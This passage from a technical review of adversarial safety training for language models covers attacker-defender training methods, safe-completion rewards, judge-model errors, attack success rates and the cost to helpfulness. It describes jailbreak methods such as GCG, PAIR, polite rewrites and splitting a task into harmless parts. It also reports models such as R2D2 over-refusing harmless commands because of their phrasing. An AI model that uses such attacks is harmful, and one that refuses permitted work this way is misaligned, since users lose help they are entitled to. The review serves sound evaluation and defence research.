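Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe on every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still produced a harmful reply, the attacker could always use it, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. The guarantee does little to ensure helpfulness, because a defender that refuses everything also meets the safety condition.

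### Separate attackers and longer memories

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that the attacker's reward should not simply be the opposite of the defender's. If it is, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps nor properly declines, without finding a jailbreak or an over-refusal. In Self-RedTeam's reward table, the defender gets 0 instead of 2 for answering a harmful prompt with harmless gibberish.

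In AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful prompt or deflects a benign one. A gibberish reply does neither, so the attacker gains nothing from it. A judge compares two replies at a time instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at choosing between replies than at giving consistent scores. On harmful prompts, the judge prefers replies that offer safe, related information. Paulus and colleagues report that the defender became both safer and more helpful.

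AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues point out that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe as a defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the roles because opposite goals produce conflicting gradients in a shared model. It keeps Self-RedTeam's main rewards and an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, but trains the attacker and the defender in turn with GRPO.

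A learning attacker can still settle on a few tricks, and the defender can then forget how to resist older ones. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, address both problems. They sort attacks into 120 combinations of risk category and style, and reward the attacker for using rare combinations. They also keep successful attacks in a pool and replay them to the defender. R2D2 has a pool too, but resets part of it at random, whereas DACE estimates how dangerous each attack still is:

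$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

Here $s$ counts the attack's successes and $f$ its failures, and both counts shrink by 10% each round so that old evidence matters less. A new attack starts with $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, which gives an estimate of 0.67. If it fails once in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to 0.49 and then 0.38. DACE removes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2, so this one stays in the pool after the first failure, which could be a chance refusal, and leaves after the second.

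Yu and colleagues report greater robustness to unfamiliar attacks without a loss of general ability. DACE uses the same two-sided refusal reward as MAGIC, so its replay pool changes which attacks the defender trains on but not the reward for refusing a benign prompt.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC give a flat refusal of a harmful prompt a higher reward than a harmless answer that stops short of refusing. OpenAI's safe-completion training removes this preference. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each reply to a safety-related prompt for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores:

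$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. The invented scores below show how the product differs from an average for a borderline request.

| Reply | $s$ | $h$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Safe general guidance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Detailed answer, mild violation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
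| Full dangerous answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Averaging the two scores rates the dangerous answer almost as high as the flat refusal, while multiplying them gives the dangerous answer a score of zero and the flat refusal a very low one. The product has no balancing weight, and multiplying either score by a constant would not change the ranking. But the balance depends on how severely the grader marks mild violations. If the detailed answer had a safety score of 0.5 instead of 0.7, its product would be 0.45 and the general guidance would rank first.

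This approach is meant for dual-use requests, where the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse by judging the user's intent, answered a neutral version in full and refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, responded to the neutral version by withholding the details and offering safer help.

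Researchers tested safe-completion training and refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison of two models similar to o4-mini, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which used safe-completion training, was also safer than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

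Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores lowest and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives scores higher. The controlled comparison changed the supervised examples as well as the reward, so it does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

These results come from far more capable models than those in most published work on adversarial training, but they provide little evidence about jailbreaks because the main experiments use requests from real users and a set of biology prompts, not attacks optimised against each model. The paper's main text also omits the number of safety prompts used in training and their share of the RL data. Kim and colleagues similarly complain that the details of OpenAI's earlier method for teaching models to reason about safety rules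 "remain undisclosed". Without the prompt mix and the grader's scale, outside researchers cannot work out what balance OpenAI chose or repeat the comparison at other settings.

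## Measuring robustness and helpfulness

Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) can differ in robustness, because the rate depends on which model judges the replies, how many attempts the attacker gets, how well the attack suits the defence and how many requests the test contains. Helpfulness scores depend just as much on how they are measured, and some cannot detect refusals.

### Judge models

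The simplest way to compute the attack success rate (ASR) is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a successful attack. When Mazeika and colleagues compared this method with human labels on about 600 replies, it agreed on only 69.9%. A reply can avoid the listed phrases without being harmful, or open with a refusal and then comply. Changing the maximum reply length also changed the ASR by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fixed that length at 512 tokens and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a judge, which agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of replies. Xhonneux and colleagues use this judge, as do Fu and Wang.

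The judge counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. The ASR therefore measures how often a model tries to comply, not how much damage its replies could do.

A judge's errors matter much more for a robust model than for a weak one, so 93% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

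| True ASR | Measured ASR | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

Training that cut the true ASR by a factor of ten would appear to cut it by a factor of five, and even a perfectly robust model would score 5%. If researchers know the share of harmful replies that the judge catches ($s$) and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags ($f$), they can recover the true rate $p$ from the measured rate $m$:

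$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

These error rates change with the model and the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including the one from Mazeika and colleagues, with 6,642 human labels. The labeled replies come from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. For plain harmful requests, Mazeika and colleagues' judge was 45% accurate on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

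This is consistent with the 93.2%, because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. That filter removed most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. If 90% of all replies are clear refusals, a judge that gets those right and guesses at random on the rest is still right 95% of the time. But the flagged replies are the ones that determine the ASR.

Most of the flagged replies in this sample were harmless. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also says that the number of replies falls with each step up its five-point scale of harm. The top three levels count as harmful, so they can't contain more than 60% of the replies.

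Adversarial training may make judging harder still, because it changes the style of the replies. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences about which reply was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes in style could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

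If a model trained on CAT's fixed refusal apologises and then complies, the judge may mark the reply as safe, which would make the ASR too low. Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful replies that the judge had marked as safe, but they don't report how many. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes no adversarially trained models, so its results don't show how large this effect is.

### Repeated attempts

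An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 5% per attempt becomes 64% over 20 attempts, so the same model's published ASR could be either 5% or 64%.

Papers measure attack success differently. Fu and Wang send each attacked prompt to the model five times and average over all the replies, which gives a success rate per attempt. Andriushchenko and Flammarion count a request as jailbroken if any of 20 attempts works. Mazeika and colleagues have the model choose the most likely token at every step, so each prompt has only one possible reply. This makes the test repeatable, but chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness in normal use, so the test misses harmful replies that would appear only occasionally.

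Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the formula can't reliably convert one kind of rate into the other. In Fu and Wang's tests of the Llama-3.1-8B model trained with CAT, GCG succeeded in 17 of 500 attempts (3.4%), with five attempts on each of 100 requests. Those successes could come from as few as 4 requests or as many as 17, so the share of requests that an attacker could break within five attempts is anywhere from 4% to 17%. Publishing the result for each request would remove this uncertainty without further testing.

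A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts per request will almost certainly produce a flagged reply, even if the model never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that can make this many attempts. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful).

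The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 22% chance that the model complied, while ten give a 92% chance that it complied at least once. Neither remedy accounts for harmful replies that the judge missed. The human labels can't be used to estimate how common those were, because they cover only flagged replies.

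### Attacks adapted to the defence

A low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the attack was poorly suited to the defence. Many defences that first looked robust have scored worse against stronger attacks adapted to them.

Mazeika and colleagues consider adapted attacks vital for testing defences that add filters around a model. For defences that change the model itself, they argue that an existing set of attacks makes robustness easier to establish. This is probably too optimistic for adversarial training, because the set often includes the attack used in training (GCG, in R2D2's case) or a similar one.

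Xhonneux and colleagues tested some of their models against an attack that its developers call adaptive. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none against the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. This is encouraging, but they ran the attack with its developers' published commands. The attack adjusted its prompts to each model, but nobody had redesigned it to exploit the weaknesses of CAT or CAPO.

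An attack can also fail because of how researchers set it up. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports that GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B varied between 71% and 85% across reasonable implementations, and fell to 47% without a system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation. A low ASR can therefore mean either a weakened attack or a better defence. Researchers can check for a weakened attack by running the same code on the original model, where the attack should succeed about as often as in other published tests.

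According to the same paper, robustness scores also rise when the test prompts resemble the prompts and harmful replies used in adversarial training, which can make a model look more robust than it is. CAT takes its harmful training prompts from HarmBench, and Xhonneux and colleagues test on 40 other prompts from the same benchmark. Fu and Wang take half of their 100 test requests from AdvBench, which makes theirs a somewhat harder test of generalisation.

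### What 40 requests can show

With 40 test requests, one success changes the ASR by 2.5 points, and no successes at all doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{40}$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this probability has dropped to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} \approx 0.088$$

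A result of 0 out of 40 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.8%. The limit would be 3.6% with 100 requests and 0.9% with 400.

Small tests also make it hard to tell which of two models is more robust. If both models face the same requests, only the requests on which their results differ help to answer this. Suppose an attack never succeeds against model A but succeeds on five requests against model B. If the models were equally robust, all five differences would favor the same model with probability $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. With six differences, the probability falls to 3.1%. In a test with 40 requests, model B's ASR therefore has to reach 15% before it differs significantly from model A's 0%.

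Repeating the test on the same requests doesn't solve the problem of having too few requests. If some requests always work and the others never do, 500 attempts on 100 requests provide no more information than one attempt on each. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* lists published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and notes that few papers in the field report any uncertainty.

The tests are this small mainly because attacks such as GCG take a lot of computing time. That doesn't excuse small tests of over-refusal, which need only one reply per prompt.

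### Knowledge, answer quality and over-refusal

Knowledge tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC, which contains school science questions, show whether training has damaged a model's knowledge. They reveal very little about refusals. Evaluators usually score ARC, for instance, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model has no chance to refuse.

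In MT-Bench, a language model grades another model's open-ended answers. Mazeika and colleagues reported scores of 6.0 for the R2D2 model and 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and concluded that R2D2 preserves general performance. Comparing R2D2 with Mistral made the loss look smaller. Elsewhere in the paper, they call Zephyr 7B the natural comparison because it shares R2D2's base model and code. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 7.28 for Zephyr and 5.74 for R2D2, a loss about three times as large.

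An average grade also doesn't distinguish refusals from poor answers. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts, earning 1 point for each refusal, and averages 8 points on the rest. Its overall score is 7.3, the same as a model that answers every prompt and averages 7.3 points. A user whose question falls in the refused 10% would get a refusal from the first model and an answer from the second.

The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers, has the same limitation. A win rate of 50% means that the two models' answers are equally good, so the number is meaningless unless the reader knows the opponent. Fu and Wang use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as the opponent, so their win rates can't be compared with those for Self-RedTeam, whose opponent was GPT-4o.

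In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%. If refusals always lose, the model could have refused 83% of the prompts and answered the rest as well as before, or it could equally have answered every prompt much less well. These problems need different remedies, but the main experiments include no over-refusal test to tell them apart.

Over-refusal tests count refusals directly, but they use different kinds of prompts. XSTest's prompts are clearly harmless, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, but the set is small and repetitive. OR-Bench is much larger, but a language model generated its prompts, and some are ambiguous. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* quotes a question about writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to understand the warning signs. A developer may want a model to refuse that prompt, so a model with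 a perfect OR-Bench score is not necessarily better than one that refuses a few prompts. The same paper recommends CoCoNot, which has 1,306 prompts similar to those in XSTest, but notes that research on defences had not yet used it.

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote a third kind of test, with 40 harmless queries such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". Almost none contain alarming words, but all are phrased as direct commands, like the harmful training prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues checked the replies by hand, which avoids judge errors but is practical only for a small set.

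### The missing chat template

A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that researchers evaluating adversarially trained models used the template in safety tests but omitted it from common utility tests such as MMLU and ARC.

Leaving out the chat template changes how the model behaves. Refusal training may affect replies inside the template far more than text outside it, so a model can refuse most requests in a chat and still do well on a utility test without the template. Users can't switch the template off for harmless questions and on for harmful ones, so they may never get the published combination of high robustness and high utility.

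Measuring utility without the chat template can be misleading. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly more than Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless queries (42.5%), while Zephyr answered all of them. Even with so few queries, chance can't explain that gap, since the 95% interval for R2D2 runs from about 27% to 59%.

When Xhonneux and colleagues used the template, R2D2 also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions (5.4%), while Zephyr refused none. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would lower R2D2's MMLU score by only about 3 points. Adding the template to a knowledge test is therefore not enough to show that a model refuses more than half of simple commands.

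CAT had this problem too. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 MMLU questions but answered nearly all of the 40 harmless queries, so the two tests support different conclusions about how cautious it is. The refusal count may also be too low for some models, because it seems to rely on the word "Sorry", which begins CAT's fixed refusal.

### Sensitivity to "Tell me"

Most of R2D2's refusals of harmless queries seem to come from its learned shortcut of treating commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" as harmful. This also explains how R2D2 could get a reasonable MT-Bench score even though that test uses the chat template. The MT-Bench prompts apparently differ enough in style from the harmful commands that the model usually answers them.

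The same shortcut weakens the model's safety. Xhonneux and colleagues rewrote harmful test requests politely, without optimising them against any model, and R2D2 complied with 12.5% of them. GCG and AutoDAN, which do optimise their prompts, never succeeded against R2D2 in the same paper. The polite requests succeeded 52.5% of the time against the original Zephyr and never against the version trained with CAT, so adversarial training does not have to cause this weakness. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the judge missed some harmful replies in these tests.

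Standard benchmarks can easily miss a model that refuses requests based on their style rather than their harm. HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly commands, while XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions. A model that refused every command and answered every question, harmful or not, would get excellent scores on both. Detecting this requires harmful and harmless requests in each style. If the refusal rate depends more on style than on harm, the model has learned the wrong distinction.

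### A minimum set of measurements

Comparing two balances between refusal and utility requires at least the following measurements:

- Every score for the original model as well as the two trained ones, with the same chat template and system prompt throughout. The original model shows what training changed, and a fixed template ensures that the robustness and helpfulness scores describe the same model in use.
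- The ASR for plain harmful requests, a token-level attack, a rewriting attack and an attack adapted to the defence. A model may resist only the kind of attack it trained against, and plain requests show whether it can refuse when there is no attack at all.
- Results for each of several hundred requests that played no part in training or tuning, after one attempt and after a larger fixed number such as 20. The number of requests limits the sampling error, and the two attempt counts show how much an attacker gains from persistence.
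- Human labels for a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each model. Without both kinds, a difference between the models' ASRs could come from the judge's false alarms or from harmful replies it missed.
- Refusal rates on ordinary requests, on harmless look-alikes such as XSTest, and on harmless requests worded like the harmful training prompts. The ordinary requests show what most users would experience, and the other two show whether the model reacts to alarming words or to phrasing.
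- A win rate against the original model, on prompts that both models answered, and a knowledge test. Leaving out refusals shows whether the answers themselves got worse, and the knowledge test can reveal lost abilities that a judge of writing quality might miss.
- At least three training runs for each balance, with an interval for every rate. Otherwise a difference between two random seeds could look like an effect of the balancing weight.

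## How much helpfulness robustness costs

Published estimates of how much usefulness a model loses through adversarial training range from almost none to most of it. The low estimates usually come from multiple-choice tests, and the high ones from tests where the model has to write a reply.

### Six models before and after CAT

Fu and Wang trained six open models with CAT, using the same balancing weight and perturbation radius for all of them. The table compares each trained model with its original. The last column is the fall in the win rate divided by the fall in the average ASR.

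| Model | GCG success | Average of six attacks | Win rate | Win-rate points lost per ASR point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 60.1% → 7.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 59.8% → 4.9% | 91.0% → 15.8% | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 21.2% → 12.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 20.5% → 2.1% | 86.0% → 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 53.8% → 12.5% | 91.1% → 77.1% | 0.3 |
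| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.7% → 6.1% | 64.0% → 41.8% | 1.4 |

Mistral and Qwen make the most useful comparison because they started with almost the same win rate and GCG success rates above 70%. Mistral gained somewhat more robustness than Qwen but lost over five times as many win-rate points. The same settings can evidently cause a tolerable loss of helpfulness in one model and an unacceptable loss in another.

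The two Llama models had less room to improve, because attacks succeeded against the originals only about a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1's win rate still fell by nearly half. (The paper's set-up description lists this model as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the exact version is uncertain.) One suffix attack, GCQ, succeeded slightly more often against Llama 2 after training (8.0%) than before (5.6%).

The last column is only a rough guide to how much helpfulness a model must lose to become robust, because the same model trained with a lower balancing weight might show a much better ratio.

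### Why knowledge tests barely move

Xhonneux and colleagues report much smaller losses, especially on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC-Easy. Their MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | Harmless queries answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, original | 38.9% | 71.4% | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.3% | 60.5% | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
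| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 37.5% | 68.8% | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4% | 71.1% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3% | 68.2% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 71.6% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 79.1% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3% | 80.2% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
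| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7% | 74.9% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

None of these models lost more than 3.6 points on MMLU. The drops on MT-Bench were larger relative to its 10-point scale, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5 points for every model except Llama 2. Llama 2 lost the least, 0.2 points on MMLU and about 0.2 on MT-Bench, while CAT cut GCG's success rate on it from 42.5% to 5%.

*MIXAT* offers the clearest evidence that a model can lose little on knowledge tests but a lot in chat, because it measures both on the same models. The table gives its scores for CAT, which the *MIXAT* team retrained, and for its own method, MixAT. MT-Bench is scored out of 100 here, and the last column is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked.

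| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | At least one attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 56.2% | 81.0% | 61.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 54.5% | 78.2% | 53.7 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 55.8% | 81.4% | 54.3 | 74.0% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 60.8% | 79.1% | 73.3 | 98.0% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 58.0% | 79.7% | 65.7 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
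| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 59.1% | 80.4% | 55.6 | 40.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 77.7% | 83.8% | 85.3 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 76.5% | 84.9% | 71.8 | 52.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75.6% | 86.2% | 62.3 | 40.4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 81.1% | 82.5% | 85.4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | 79.7% | 83.1% | 72.4 | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | 80.7% | 83.9% | 70.3 | 47.2% | 7.5% |

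The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.4 points on MMLU after MixAT training and gained 1.4 on ARC-Easy. It also stopped answering more than half of XSTest's harmless questions. Across all eight trained models, MMLU fell by at most 2.8 points, while compliance on XSTest fell by 25 to 59. The paper describes its utility scores as competitive, which fits the first two columns much better than the fourth. (For MixAT on Zephyr, the text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% in place of the table's 15%.)

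The way evaluators score multiple-choice tests explains much of the gap. Suppose a model gives the correct letter B a probability of 0.4, the other three letters 0.1 each, and "Sorry" 0.3. Training then raises "Sorry" to 0.93 and cuts B to 0.04 and the others to 0.01 each. In a chat, the model would now almost always refuse. A test that compares only the four letters still marks it correct, because B is still four times as likely as each other letter. Running the test without the chat template hides refusals further.

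Intact knowledge matters to anyone who hopes to fix an over-cautious model later, but it doesn't much help a user whose question the model declines.

### The same model in two papers

Comparisons between papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one. Xhonneux and colleagues report PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% in their text but 60% in a figure and a table. The table above uses 60%. *MIXAT* also tested the released R2D2 model and found that PAIR succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

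The figure for the released CAT version of Zephyr changed in the other direction, from 10% in the CAT paper's text to 42.5% in *MIXAT*. CAT therefore looks far more robust to PAIR than R2D2 in the CAT paper, but far less robust in *MIXAT*. Both papers used 40 requests from HarmBench, but *MIXAT* left out those about copyright. PAIR's strength also depends on how well another language model rewrites the request, so it can easily vary between set-ups.

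Utility scores also differ between the two papers. The original Zephyr scored 60.3% on MMLU in one and 56.2% in the other, a larger difference than any MMLU loss from training in either table.

For Mistral, too, the papers agree that CAT reduces helpfulness, but they give no common figure for how much. Xhonneux and colleagues' version answered all 40 harmless queries but lost 14% of its MT-Bench score, whereas Fu and Wang's lost 83% of its win rate. The two groups measured helpfulness differently, started from different releases of Mistral (v0.1 and v0.3), updated different sets of weights and used different loss cut-offs.

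### The argument that the cost is inherent

Researchers studying image classifiers raised the same question years earlier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a simple classification task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, even with unlimited training data.

Each input in the task has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with an average of $\eta$ in the direction of the label. With 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier should rely on them. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features point, on average, to the wrong label. The same shift is too small to change the sign of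 the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 before the attack.

Take 10,000 inputs. In 500 of them the strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of these 500 right, which it can do only by trusting the weak features over the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features in the other 9,500 inputs. These now look just like the 500, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other, and the classifier trusts the weak features at least 80% of the time. It gets no more than 1,900 right. In general, if the accuracy without an attack is at least $1-\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$,

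$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacked inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The objection has some force because, with the numbers above, the odds are more than three million to one that a typical attacked input belongs to the class its weak features indicate. The attack has in effect changed the correct answer, so it seems harsh to count the classifier's matching prediction as an error.

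Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that an attack can push across the decision boundary.

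One example divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the attacker's reach, say 0.1, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors without an attack, but its error under attack is 100% because every point is within reach of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label is useless, yet it is more robust because its error is 50% with or without an attack.

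If the stripes stand for harmful and harmless requests, always giving the same label means refusing everything. A jailbreaker has no reason to alter a harmless request, so only attacks on the harmful stripes count. The accurate model has an ASR of 100% and no over-refusal, while the model that always refuses has an ASR of 0% but refuses every harmless request. Completely protecting one harmful stripe requires refusing both of its neighbours.

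Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as the KL divergence between the predictions on the clean and the attacked input, weighted by $\beta$. A model that makes the same prediction for every input has zero penalty, so TRADES needs the ordinary loss for the same reason CAT needs the utility loss.

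### Whether real data leave room for both

In both examples, different classes are so close together that an attacker can turn an input from one class into an input from another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is true of real images. In four standard datasets, they measured the distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel.

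| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Images from different classes were always more than twice the attack radius apart, once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images were removed. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class can therefore be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attack moves an image by at most 0.031, less than half the gap of 0.212 between classes, so the nearest class stays the same.

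Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not the data. The robust networks they tested did much better on their training images than on new ones, and dropout, a standard remedy for this, improved accuracy both with and without attacks on some datasets. But the proof shows only that a good classifier exists, not how to find it from a limited number of examples.

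A similar calculation applies to CAT's attack, which here has a radius of 0.05, or a twentieth of the average embedding length. Two prompts of the same length can become confusable only if every pair of corresponding embeddings is within a tenth of the average embedding length. For two embeddings of average length, this requires a cosine similarity above 0.995. "House" and "balloon" are very unlikely to be that close, so CAT's attack could not turn a request to blow up a house into a request to blow up a balloon, or the reverse. In principle, a model can refuse everything within CAT's radius of a harmful prompt and still answer harmless prompts that look similar.

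Real jailbreaks do not stay within such a radius, since an attacker can rewrite the whole request. But a rewrite is only useful to the attacker if a direct answer to it would still do harm. A question about stabbing a balloon cannot be a successful jailbreak, because an honest answer to it is harmless. Wording and grammar are like the weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because an attacker can change them freely. What an answer would enable is closer to the strong feature. Relying on the strong feature alone lowers accuracy in the image example, but in chat, much over-refusal seems to come from relying on the weak features, as when R2D2 refused harmless commands because of their phrasing. A model that judged requests by what they would enable could refuse more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests.

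### Requests that really are ambiguous

No rule can handle every request correctly, because an honest chemist and a poisoner might send exactly the same words. The model then has to treat them alike, however it was trained.

Suppose 2 of every 100 people who send a certain question intend harm. If the model refuses, it turns away 98 people who mean no harm, and if it answers, it helps the 2 who do. If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, answering does as much harm as 40 needless refusals, so it is better than refusing 98 people. If a harmful answer is 60 times as bad, answering does as much harm as 120 needless refusals, so refusing is better. Better training can't reduce both errors here. A partial answer, like those that OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards, can ease this tradeoff by leaving out the most dangerous details.

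Attackers can also create ambiguity by splitting a harmful task into questions that are each harmless on their own. Refusing all such questions would make the model useless for ordinary science, but answering them all would let the attacker combine the answers to complete the task.

However, ambiguity can't explain most of the losses in the *MIXAT* table. XSTest's harmless questions are clear to a human reader, and the original models answered at least 98% of them. A model that refuses half of them has made mistakes that a better rule would avoid. Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation on other tests. *MIXAT* lists unclear intent in some test prompts, including some in MT-Bench, as a source of noise in its scores.

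### How far better training reduces the cost

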